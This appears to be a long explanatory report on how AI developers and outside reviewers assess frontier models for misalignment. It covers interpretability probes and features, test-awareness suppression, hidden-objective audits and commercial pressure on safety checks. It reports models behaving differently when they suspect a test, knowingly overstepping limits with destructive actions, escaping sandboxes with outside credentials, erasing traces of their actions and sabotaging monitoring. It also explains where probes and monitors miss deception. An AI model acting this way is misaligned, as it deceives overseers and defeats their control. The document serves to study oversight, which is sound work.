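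Apollo's pilot at OpenAI tries to combine these sources. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims that a team of six will examine over four months: training did not encourage models to subvert oversight; strong tests do not bring out subversion; models have not attempted it during internal use; and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The first claim addresses Cotra's worry that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to do well on the alignment tests. Better tests cannot remove this worry, so an assessor has to look at the training itself.

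### METR's reviews of Anthropic's argument

Outsiders can also check the written argument. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In October it reviewed the misalignment section of the August Risk Report.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly light. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did no testing of their own. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication, but did neither. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

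According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. This reassurance differs from that of a successful alignment assessment, because if a model could not carry out a serious plan in secret, its developer needs no firm view about whether it would try. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and developers then have to rely more on the alignment assessment. The first limitation Anthropic lists in its own analysis is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The second is that capabilities or behaviour might change suddenly as models grow. Anthropic also names evaluation awareness as a limitation.

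METR's next review suggests that Anthropic's models may already be close to some of the relevant limits. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by then. According to thezvi, METR separately estimated, for a later internal model, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

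For the November review, METR thus both measured something important itself and examined whether the developer's written argument followed from the evidence. Examining the argument takes much less work, but an assessor who does only that has to accept the developer's test results as given. In October, METR could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its report, but not whether the alignment assessment behind the report would have caught a hidden flaw.

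The terms of the November review were also better. On 14 October METR had published its approach to risk assessment, including its rules on transparency. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions, so readers can tell where they are relying on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

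## What do interpretability tools add?

The same behaviour can have different causes inside a model, and interpretability tools give a developer some evidence about which one produced it. In the earlier example of an agent that introduced an error into monitoring software, the reviewer started with an estimate of a 1 in 200 chance of sabotage, and the log did not change it.

Examining the model's activations might change that estimate. Suppose an internal sign of concealment accompanies 60% of deliberate errors and 3% of honest ones (both rates are invented). If the reviewer finds the sign, the odds of sabotage rise 20-fold, which raises the probability from 0.5% to about 9%. That is enough to justify a closer investigation, though ten out of eleven errors with the sign would still be honest.

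In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model was aware at the time that it was overstepping. The evidence of awareness came from interpretability. The actions alone could also have come from a model that had misunderstood its limits. The difference matters because clearer instructions might help a model that misunderstands its limits but would do little for one that knowingly exceeds them.

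Here, "aware" means only that while the model broke rules, it showed internal activity that researchers had linked to breaking rules. How much anyone can conclude from this depends on how the researchers found that activity.

### Probes

A probe takes activations that the model has already computed and turns them into a single score:

score = σ(w·h + b)

- *h* is the list of activations at one point in the model while it processes a piece of text.
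- *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, which set how much each activation counts and in which direction.
- *w·h* is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight.
- *b* is a constant that raises or lowers every score by shifting the total.
- σ converts the total, *z*, into a number between 0 and 1, using σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A real *h* contains thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let *w* be (1.5, −1) and *b* be −1. If the activations are (2, 1), the total is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the score is about 0.73. If they are (0.5, 2), the total is 0.75 − 2 − 1 = −2.25, and the score is about 0.10. A probe for deception would flag the first text but not the second.

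Researchers obtain *w* and *b* from labelled examples. They might give the model a thousand honest answers and a thousand deceptive ones, store the activations for each, and let software adjust *w* and *b* until the deceptive answers score high and the honest ones low. Half of these examples are deceptive, whereas in daily work the share might be one in a million, so a score of 0.73 doesn't mean that a text has a 73% chance of being deceptive.

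Dependence on examples also causes a probe's main weakness, which is that it can miss kinds of deception its training examples didn't include. If the example above had a third activation that was zero in every training example, the software would have no evidence that it mattered and would give it no weight, making *w* (1.5, −1, 0). If a new kind of deception raised only the third activation, the model might produce (0.5, 2, 10), but the score would still be 0.10 because the probe multiplies the 10 by zero. In practice the weight would seldom be exactly zero, but a weight that isn't based on relevant examples is not much better.

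A probe can also learn the wrong distinction from its training examples. If all the deceptive examples came from coding and all the honest ones from conversation, the probe could separate them perfectly by detecting code. It would then seem accurate until someone tested it on honest coding work, which it would label deceptive. Developers can catch this by testing a probe on material that differs from its training examples in topic, length and style, but only if they think of the relevant difference.

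Developers have nevertheless taken probes further into routine monitoring than any other interpretability tool. Taylor and colleagues reported in May 2026 that simple techniques of this kind were starting to appear in some production uses, citing work by Kramár and colleagues from the same year. OpenAI also uses probes to screen part of its internal traffic.

Probes are appealing because they require little computation. A model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token, and a probe that reads 10,000 activations adds about 20,000. A developer could run hundreds of probes on every token with less computation than a second model would need to read a small part of the transcript.

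### Features with names

To build a probe, researchers have to decide in advance what they are looking for. Sparse autoencoders let them begin without a list. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each *d* is a feature, a fixed pattern of activations, and each *a* is the strength of that feature in the text. Researchers train the network to reproduce *h* accurately while keeping almost all the strengths at zero. The dictionary may hold millions of features, of which a few dozen might be active on a particular word. Researchers then read the passages in which a feature is strongest and name it, for example, "apology" or "error in computer code".

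The names make these features far easier to work with than raw activations, but they can also make a finding seem more certain than it is. Suppose a dictionary contains the features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which researchers have named "software tests" and "concealment". The activations (2, 1) from earlier are then exactly 1.25 times the first feature plus 1.25 times the second, and a reviewer would read this as the model hiding something about a test.

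A second dictionary might also contain the feature (0.89, 0.45), named "editing a file". The same activations are about 2.24 times that feature alone. Since training favours descriptions with fewer features, researchers using this dictionary would see "editing a file" and not "concealment", even though the model is the same. With thousands of activations, researchers have more ways to tell a good description from a bad one, but the dictionary still affects what they see.

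*Section 4b*, hugobowne's summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic used features to monitor training transcripts automatically. Anthropic chose features related to concerns such as deception, reward hacking and recognition of tests, picked out transcripts in which those features were unusually strong, grouped similar transcripts and had people read them. The results included two cases in which early versions of the model had removed traces of what they had done. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 later in April 2026, it treated the method as established.

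This is a sensible use of an imperfect tool because people use the features only to choose which transcripts to read. A badly named feature wastes some of their time but doesn't determine what they conclude. The approach also finds cases that a text search would miss. According to *Section 4a*, internal signs of rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation were regularly active while Mythos Preview misbehaved, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of them.

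That finding needs a comparison before it can support a judgement about intent. A model that considers breaking a rule and decides to obey may also have an active feature for rule violation, much as a person has to think about theft to decide against it. The comparison should therefore measure how much stronger the feature is when the model goes on to break the rule. In the example of the sabotaged software, the sign helped the reviewer only because of the gap between 60% and 3%. If it had also accompanied half of the honest errors, finding it would hardly have changed her estimate.

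Features have also been less useful as detectors than researchers hoped. *The Story So Far*, Astral Codex Ten's plain-language guide to the field, reports that attempts to use them for practical tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. A plausible reason is that anyone with a good set of labelled lies can train a probe directly on all the activations, whereas a sparse autoencoder discards whatever its dictionary cannot describe. The autoencoder has an advantage when nobody has labelled examples, but its results are also hardest to check then.

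Anthropic later experimented with features, attribution graphs and activation oracles as practical tools in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. An attribution graph traces which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer, so researchers can follow a chain of causes instead of looking at a list of features. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary words. The oracle is the most convenient of the three and perhaps the easiest to trust too much, because it can give a fluent answer that depends more on the wording of the question than on the activations.

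In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published work on verbalizable representations, which are internal states that a model can put into words. For these, a developer can check a feature's name in a second way, by asking the model what it is representing and comparing its answer with the activations. Agreement makes the name more credible. If the answer doesn't match the activations, either the name or the answer is wrong, and the developer knows which feature to investigate.

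### Changing what the model represents

A probe or feature can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. A model may register that an email looks fake and behave exactly as it would have done anyway. To find out whether a feature affects behaviour, researchers change it and let the model continue:

h′ = h + αd

Here *d* is the feature and α sets the size of the change. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The researchers then give the model the same task with and without the change and compare its behavior.

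Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes how Anthropic used this method on the problem of models that recognise tests. Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, showed that it suspected a test about 13% of the time, much more than earlier models. For instance, when an automated auditor pressed it to agree with the auditor's politics, the model replied that it thought it was being tested and would prefer honesty about what was happening.

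Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5's features at different stages of training and found that some had grown stronger, including ones it named "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". These features were active when the model read fictional emails that researchers had written to elicit blackmail. When Anthropic suppressed the features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

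The natural interpretation is that recognising the test had been holding the misbehaviour back, but the names of the features allow another. A feature for suspicious content presumably responds to real frauds as well as to artificial tests, so suppressing it could make a model less wary in general. A less wary model might cooperate with a harmful request whether or not it suspected a test. Large changes to activations can also damage a model's performance, which researchers can check for by suppressing unrelated features just as strongly. Separating suspicion of tests from general wariness is harder, because the model may not represent them separately.

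Later results were less striking. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's findings for that model, released in February 2026. Suppression made the model modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse, but had limited effects on its other behaviour and little effect on awareness it did not put into words.

That last detail makes the small effects hard to interpret. The invented model from earlier misbehaves in 10% of apparently real situations and 1% of recognised tests, so it misbehaves in 2.8% of all tests when it recognises 80% of them. Removing all recognition would raise the measured rate to the true figure of 10%. Lowering recognition only to 70% would raise the measured rate to 3.7%, and researchers might conclude that recognition hardly mattered. Unless they know how much recognition they removed, they can't tell whether the model is robustly well-behaved or the experiment failed.

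In nearly a third of test runs on Mythos Preview, two months later, Anthropic's tools detected signs that the model suspected it was being tested, although its reasoning text did not mention this. Suppressing those signs made some of its alignment scores worse. As with Opus 4.6, the experiment could only remove the kind of awareness that Anthropic knew how to find.

By November the question had become more pressing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened isolated environment, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The outputs of Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, also expressed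 suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

A fall from 39% to 3.1% in about five months may reflect a real improvement, or it may partly reflect the model getting better at spotting tests. Behavioural testing has trouble distinguishing these explanations because the model could recognise any new test too. Researchers can instead suppress most of the model's recognition of tests and measure the rate again. If the rate stayed near 3%, the improvement would look real. If it climbed back towards 21%, much of the improvement would have come from recognition, or from a more general caution that the suppression also removed.

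### What did the auditing experiment test?

Suppression helps to explain behaviour that a developer already knows about. In a more ambitious auditing experiment in 2025, Marks and colleagues had teams search for a model's hidden objective without knowing what it was. Only the team without access to the model's weights and training data failed to find it.

The three successful teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoder features, attempts to provoke the behaviour, and analysis of the training data. Features can give investigators leads. For example, a team that notices an unexpected feature for errors in scoring software can look for the training documents that activate it most strongly, and those documents may explain the model's odd behaviour.

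But each team got either both the weights and the training data or neither, so comparing the teams cannot show how much interpretability contributed. A team with the data and no interpretability tools might have done just as well by searching the documents for anything strange. The result could also be chance, since there were only four teams. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would still have been a 1 in 4 chance that it was the team without access.

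Marks and colleagues followed the contest with a study of eight auditing techniques, this time with people who knew the answer. Such a study can show what each technique is able to reveal, but it is an easier test than the contest. Once investigators know that a model aims for high scores from faulty scoring software, a feature that responds to such software looks like an obvious clue. Without that knowledge, they would have had to pick it out from a great many features, most of them irrelevant.

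A cleaner experiment would give some teams the weights alone, some the data alone, some both and some neither, with enough teams in each group to rule out luck. It would also need several models with different flaws. The result would especially help outside assessors, who may have to choose which kind of access to press for when a developer will not grant everything.

Within months, Anthropic was using the techniques in its published assessments, beginning with Sonnet 4.5. These assessments are harder than the contest because investigators don't know whether there is a flaw to find, so they don't know when to stop, and nobody can tell them afterwards whether they were right.

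Some flaws may also leave nothing for a concealment detector to find. Besides sandbagging models that are unaware of their own flaw, Taylor's personal note on AISI's report lists isolated backdoors, in which a particular trigger sets off behaviour the model otherwise never shows, and misalignment that appears only under certain conditions. Researchers can hope to locate the knowledge a model withholds when it has a hidden objective like the one in the contest, but a model with a backdoor may have no relevant thought until the trigger appears.

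### Signal beyond behavioural tests

Anthropic's alignment goal, set in February 2026, included using interpretability in a way that produced "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone." This is a good standard because a second method can be accurate and still add nothing to what the first one found.

Behavioural tests might find 80 of 100 hidden flaws, and interpretability might find 60. If all 60 are among the 80, interpretability reveals no new flaws. If the two methods succeed independently, interpretability will also find 12 of the 20 flaws that the tests missed, raising the total to 92. Real methods probably fall somewhere in between. Researchers often record activations during the same simulated tasks used for behavioural tests, so both methods will miss flaws that appear only in situations nobody thought to simulate.

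Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest case in which the tools changed a conclusion. It scored much better on behavioural tests than earlier models, and on those scores alone Anthropic could have credited the whole improvement to better alignment. After the suppression experiment, as Transformer reports, Anthropic attributed part of the improvement to the model recognising that it was being tested, and wrote that it could not rule out that this had helped keep measured deception low. With that recognition suppressed, the model was still at least as well aligned as its predecessors. Behavioural tests had already shown that the model recognised some tests, but they could not show how it would have behaved in those tests if it had not recognised them.

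The experiment did not show why recognizing a test mattered. Anthropic suspects the model keeps its ethical principles more firmly in mind when it notices a test, and saw no sign that it was trying to fool its evaluators. The practical problem is the same either way, because customers would use the model in situations where nothing reminds it to be careful.

In the testing of Mythos Preview before internal use, the interpretability results only matched the other evidence. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen lines of assessment in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. *Section 4a* adds that these tests missed the model's most concerning behaviours, which came to light only afterwards. The dozen clean results gave much less assurance than a dozen independent checks would have, because they all missed the same things.

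When Anthropic retired the goal in October 2026, it said that interpretability had become an important part of how it assesses alignment. That statement describes how much Anthropic uses the tools, but not how often they found something that the behavioural tests had not, which is what the original standard required.

The cards suggest that what interpretability adds varies from model to model. In June, it supplied one of the main findings about Mythos 5, that the model internally represented its actions as overstepping. In September, Anthropic based its summary of Mythos 5.1's alignment findings entirely on behavioural audits, monitoring of internal use and other behavioural tests. The analysis of the model's internals takes up about four of that card's roughly 50 pages on alignment, under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment". Page counts are a crude measure, but as the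 heading indicates, Anthropic used interpretability in that assessment mainly to check how far it could trust the behavioural results.

AISI was more cautious in May. Taylor and colleagues called methods that examine a model's internals a promising backstop, but judged the more advanced ones, which auditors use experimentally, not yet mature enough for broad use where safety depends on them. The two positions are compatible. A tool can be important to an assessment because it raises doubts that nothing else would, as it did for Sonnet 4.5, and still be too unreliable for a clean result to justify releasing a model.

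A positive finding from interpretability tools is easier to interpret than a negative one because little is known about what the tools miss. If a researcher suppresses a feature and the model misbehaves more, the effect is real even if its cause is uncertain. If every feature for deception is inactive, the model may be honest, the dictionary may lack the right feature, or the flaw may not involve deception. To judge how much a negative result means, a developer would need to know how often the tools detect flaws planted in model organisms, and Anthropic has done less of that testing than it intended. Its researchers also have limited time, so interpretability work on a new model may finish after the model is released.

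Future models could make interpretability tools less useful before the tools mature. AISI lists interpretable internal representations among the properties of today's systems that may not last. The experts it interviewed disagreed about how much models will come to rely on concepts that humans don't have. Researchers could still use a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for such a concept, and suppress the feature to see what changed. But they would struggle to name it, and a reviewer who doesn't know what a feature represents can't tell from its activity whether the model is doing anything wrong.

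## How does pressure to release quickly reach these checks?

AI developers earn most of their money from their newest models, so a check that delays a release also delays income. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The company's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

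A week's delay would cost much less than $1.3 billion, because customers would keep using the older models. If a new model would raise sales by a tenth, each week of delay would cost about $130 million. The greater danger for the company is losing customers to a competitor. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) links the slowdown partly to Claude models that people disliked and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

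Anthropic describes this pressure in its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the American public. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), the company tells investors that its success depends largely on having the most advanced models. It also warns that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay regardless of how well its models sell.

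Pressure to release quickly can affect these checks even when nobody orders staff to skip a test. It can shape ordinary decisions about schedules, staff and computing power, as well as the rules for stopping and how people interpret unclear results.

### Models in use before the audit is complete

Checks on a finished model come late in the schedule, so they lose time when earlier work overruns and the release date stays fixed. For example, a developer might plan to finish training on 1 March and release the model on 1 April. If training ends ten days late, the assessment loses about a third of its time.

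In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in an alignment goal, which it later retired, that interpretability work on new models was "at risk of taking longer than initial release dates." If that work ran late, the company would have to delay the release or rely on the behavioural tests.

Interpretability work led Anthropic to attribute part of the improvement in Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavioural scores to the model recognising tests. If that work had finished a month after the release, Anthropic would have had only the flattering scores when deciding whether to release the model.

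Under the same goal, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the company's policy on catastrophic risks, "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use of a new model before the audit is complete. Anthropic then had to finish the audit and seek a second approval within a reasonable period, and it promised to examine these decisions in its Risk Reports.

A good argument for this rule is that internal use produces evidence that tests do not. The tests of Claude Mythos Preview before internal use missed its most concerning behaviours. A company that waited for a perfect audit might learn less than one that gave the model to a few closely monitored staff.

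But the order of the two steps affects how hard it is to say no. If approval is refused before internal use begins, staff keep working as they were. Six weeks into use, they may have built the model into their research, and withdrawing it would interrupt projects all over the company. An audit finding would then have to be more serious to lead to the same decision. "A reasonable period" also sets no date when the temporary approval lapses. When Anthropic retired the goal in October, it did not mention whether the rule would continue.

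The time available for these checks may shrink further. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that, once AI helps to build its successors, new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. Companies going public commonly list every risk they can think of, so the warning is weak evidence that this will happen. But it is consistent with what Anthropic wrote about interpretability before it was offering shares to the public.

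### Testers with days instead of weeks

Outside testers have described similar pressure. In July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face attack, some told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and its usage limits kept them from running large evaluations in the time they had.

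The lost time matters most for rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one session out of 5,000, a tester who runs 1,000 sessions a day has about a 94% chance of seeing it at least once in two weeks, but about a 45% chance in three days. If the usage limit also cuts the tester to 200 sessions a day, the three-day chance falls to about 11%. In each case, the tester might truthfully report finding nothing.

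Testing is also becoming more expensive. Models now score so highly on many routine cybersecurity tests that the results no longer distinguish between them, and harder tests use more computing power. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a version of a popular test built on serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would be bidding against governments.

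Twenty such vulnerabilities would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million. That could be too much for a small evaluator, but at its third-quarter rate Anthropic takes in $2 million about every 15 minutes. At least for this kind of expense, developers could afford much better tests, and there is a shortage because so little of their money reaches the testers.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers don't demand more because developers grant access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side." He thinks the short windows, limited access and expensive tests all follow from this. A tester who publicly complains about having only three days may not be given access again.

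These accounts are limited evidence because Axios does not say how many testers lost time or which developers cut it, and people who sell or carry out evaluations have an interest in longer ones. But the dependence Chan describes would also discourage testers from giving those details.

Inside a company, the checks compete for resources with other safety work as well as with products. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of a project on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September to use the same resources for a broader security goal. That may well have been the right choice, but a company that has to take staff from one safety project to advance another has little spare capacity when a new model needs checking sooner than expected.

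### Waiting for permission

Some checks slow the people whose speed the company values most. A safeguard that pauses an agent until a person approves its next step delays work, while storing a transcript doesn't and an automated review after the session usually doesn't. The same pause holds up more work as agents improve. If an agent works eight times as fast as a person, a ten-minute wait loses as much work as a person would do in 80 minutes. A researcher who runs 20 agents and has to approve one request a day from each, at five minutes per request, spends an hour and 40 minutes a day on approvals.

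Developers therefore have a commercial reason, as well as the technical ones, to let agents act first and review the records later. They also have a reason to exempt work that seems safe. Each exemption may be sensible by itself, but the supposedly sealed evaluations of 2026 also seemed safe, so some exempted work may turn out not to be.

As part of its project on extreme security, Anthropic tested how much productivity staff would lose under another kind of protection, isolated computing environments. In May, the company was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon.

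That project suggests that a developer can at first underestimate what its researchers will tolerate. It concerned isolation rather than logging, so it does not show how much monitoring slows people down.

Anthropic explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, that it publishes dated safety goals partly to force itself to do work that is otherwise hard to prioritise. Such work may require several teams to give something up, and it can be "at cross-purposes" with what would help the company compete and sell in the short term. Safety staff can cite the public date when they disagree with a team that has its own deadline.

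### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

A firm rule for stopping protects a check from this kind of argument, because staff do not have to persuade others to accept each delay. Anthropic had such a rule in earlier versions of its policy, where it promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model's level of risk. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

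Anthropic could always change this promise by revising its policy, and had said that it might if other developers did not accept similar limits. But the promise let outsiders ask before each release whether the safeguards were ready, and it made clear what should happen if they were not.

Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. It argues that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. The world might then be less safe than if that developer had continued. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. He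 presented the change as a renewed commitment to safety.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It has kept some commitments that apply only if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also promises to publish safety goals and regular Risk Reports, in which it explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks.

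This changes what happens when the evidence is incomplete. Under the old promise, a missing safeguard was enough reason to pause. Now someone who wants a pause has to argue that the risk outweighs the benefits. They may have only an unexplained test result, while the benefits include revenue that finance staff can estimate to the nearest million.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic has almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. The company promises to make a good argument, but, he writes, "They decide what is a good argument." He sympathises with its inability to list every red line in advance, but thinks it is a bad sign if it can't name any. He says the parts that still matter most are the Risk Reports, the public goals, and the points at which senior executives, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto a big advance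 in capability.

Both sides have a point. A promise that a company can rewrite was always weaker than it looked, as Anthropic showed by rewriting its own. But Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful rivals continue, had not yet arisen, so it gave up the rule before learning the consequences of keeping it.

Anthropic can still pause when its managers want to, even though it dropped the promise. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that it has since delayed training a new model by more than a month. But outsiders can no longer tell in advance when it should pause.

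### A race that careful developers can lose

Anthropic's reasoning resembles a mathematical model of competition between AI developers that appeared 13 years earlier. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

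score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

For example, a team with capability 1.0 and safety 0.5 scores 0.5. It loses to a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.6. The chance of disaster is then 80%, whereas it would have been 50% if the more careful team had won.

That example holds each team's safety fixed, so it shows only how the scoring works. In the full model, teams choose their level of safety with their rivals in mind. Armstrong and colleagues find that when teams know their own capabilities, the most capable one still wins but may have to cut precautions to do so.

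How far it cuts them depends partly on what the paper calls enmity, *e*. At *e* = 0, a team does not care who succeeds. At *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, the leader's safety is

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

When the leader's capability is 1.0, the second team's is 0.8 and enmity is at its highest, the leader's safety is therefore 0.2. If it took any more precautions, its score would fall below 0.8, and the second team could win by taking almost none. The leader wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the second team would be less willing to run that risk, so the leader could raise its safety to 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall to 60%.

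The same rule can test Anthropic's argument about pausing alone, although Armstrong and colleagues do not use it that way. Suppose that the leader drops out and leaves the others to race. With the highest enmity, the outcome depends on how close the remaining teams are:

| Teams in the race | Gap between the top two | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0, 0.8 and a weaker third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% |
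| Leader pauses, leaving 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Leader pauses, leaving 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% |

Anthropic's argument holds in the second row, where the pause leaves two closely matched rivals who cut their precautions even further, but not in the third, where the new leader is far enough ahead to be more careful. So even in this simple model, a pause by one company can make the world safer or less safe. The real market looks more like the second row, since Yeni Şafak reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept its lead for long.

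Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowledge of capabilities can increase the danger. With two teams, the highest enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It rises to about 67% if every team knows every team's capability. Developers now publish detailed scores for each new model, which rivals can use to judge how close the competition is. This result is only about knowledge of capabilities, so it is not a reason to keep the findings of safety checks secret.

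The model leaves out a lot. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams might be unsure about capabilities or the safety of their own work, that enmity might vary between teams, and that a real race would develop step by step. The model also has only one race with one winner, whereas real developers release new AI systems every few months and can recover from a bad quarter. In the model, no government or customer can punish a careless team.

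Precautions in the model also only slow a team down. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that teams would need some safety just to build something that works in the real world. Another suggested adding a government regulator. Either change could weaken the race, so the model shows how competition can reduce safety, but not by how much in practice.

For internal oversight, the model's most important omission is uncertainty about safety. A team in the model that chooses a safety of 0.5 gets exactly that and knows it. A real developer has to estimate its AI's safety from monitors, alignment assessments and interpretability, all of which can be wrong. A developer that cuts these checks may become less safe and will also know less about its AI's safety.

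### Who decides what an unclear result means?

The people who interpret these checks usually work for the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic assessed its own catastrophic risks in its first Risk Report, published in February 2026. Under its current policy, it also judges whether the benefits justify those risks.

When a test result is unclear, a commercial interest can affect the release decision without anyone lying. Suppose a test suggests a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and a four-week delay costing about $500 million would let the developer find and fix it. If the flaw would cost the company $5 billion, then counting only that loss, the delay is worthwhile only when the chance of a flaw is above 10%, so the company should release the model. But if the same flaw would cost everyone together $50 billion, then counting all losses, the delay is worthwhile at any chance above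 1%. Two honest people could agree on the evidence and disagree about the release because one of them counted only the company's losses.

The wish to release can also affect how often people check a result. Suppose a reviewer wrongly dismisses a correct warning 20% of the time. If staff send each unwelcome warning to up to three reviewers and stop as soon as one dismisses it, they will discard about 49% of correct warnings. Even if each review is careful and honest, rechecking bad news more often than good news biases the outcome.

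In at least one documented case, reviewers at Anthropic discarded correct warnings while the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. The reviewers had a heavy workload, but it doesn't follow that they had a release date in mind. Pressure that biases reviewers' judgement is generally the hardest kind to document, because a biased judgement and an honest mistake look much the same in the records.

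The best available testimony comes from former employees. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving ahead. He had joined earlier that year because of the company's reputation for safety. His account is brief and comes from a critic of the company, but it matches Anthropic's own description of safety work conflicting with commercial priorities.

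Anthropic's legal structure should counter some of this pressure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect a majority of the board.

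Directors who have a duty to balance these interests still decide how much weight each one gets. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust will act as an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The trust is also far removed from most of the judgements that matter, because several employees will have decided which warnings were false alarms and how to summarise the rest before a question reaches the board.

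### Commercial reasons to keep watching

Financial incentives favour a faster release, but they also give even a purely commercial company some reason to watch its models. A developer that neglects oversight can lose customers, face lawsuits or have to stop work after an incident.

Anthropic's largest customers have considerable power over it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that five of them provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Most customers pay by usage, so they can cut their spending without waiting for a contract to end. A bank would have good reason to cut its spending if its coding agent weakened tests and reported success, and internal monitoring may catch that behavior before the bank does.

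Customers are less likely to notice flaws that appear only inside the company developing the model, and they may dislike the safeguards. Mowshowitz lists the data retention required for Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, among the company's third-quarter difficulties. A customer with confidential files may prefer a competitor that deletes them sooner.

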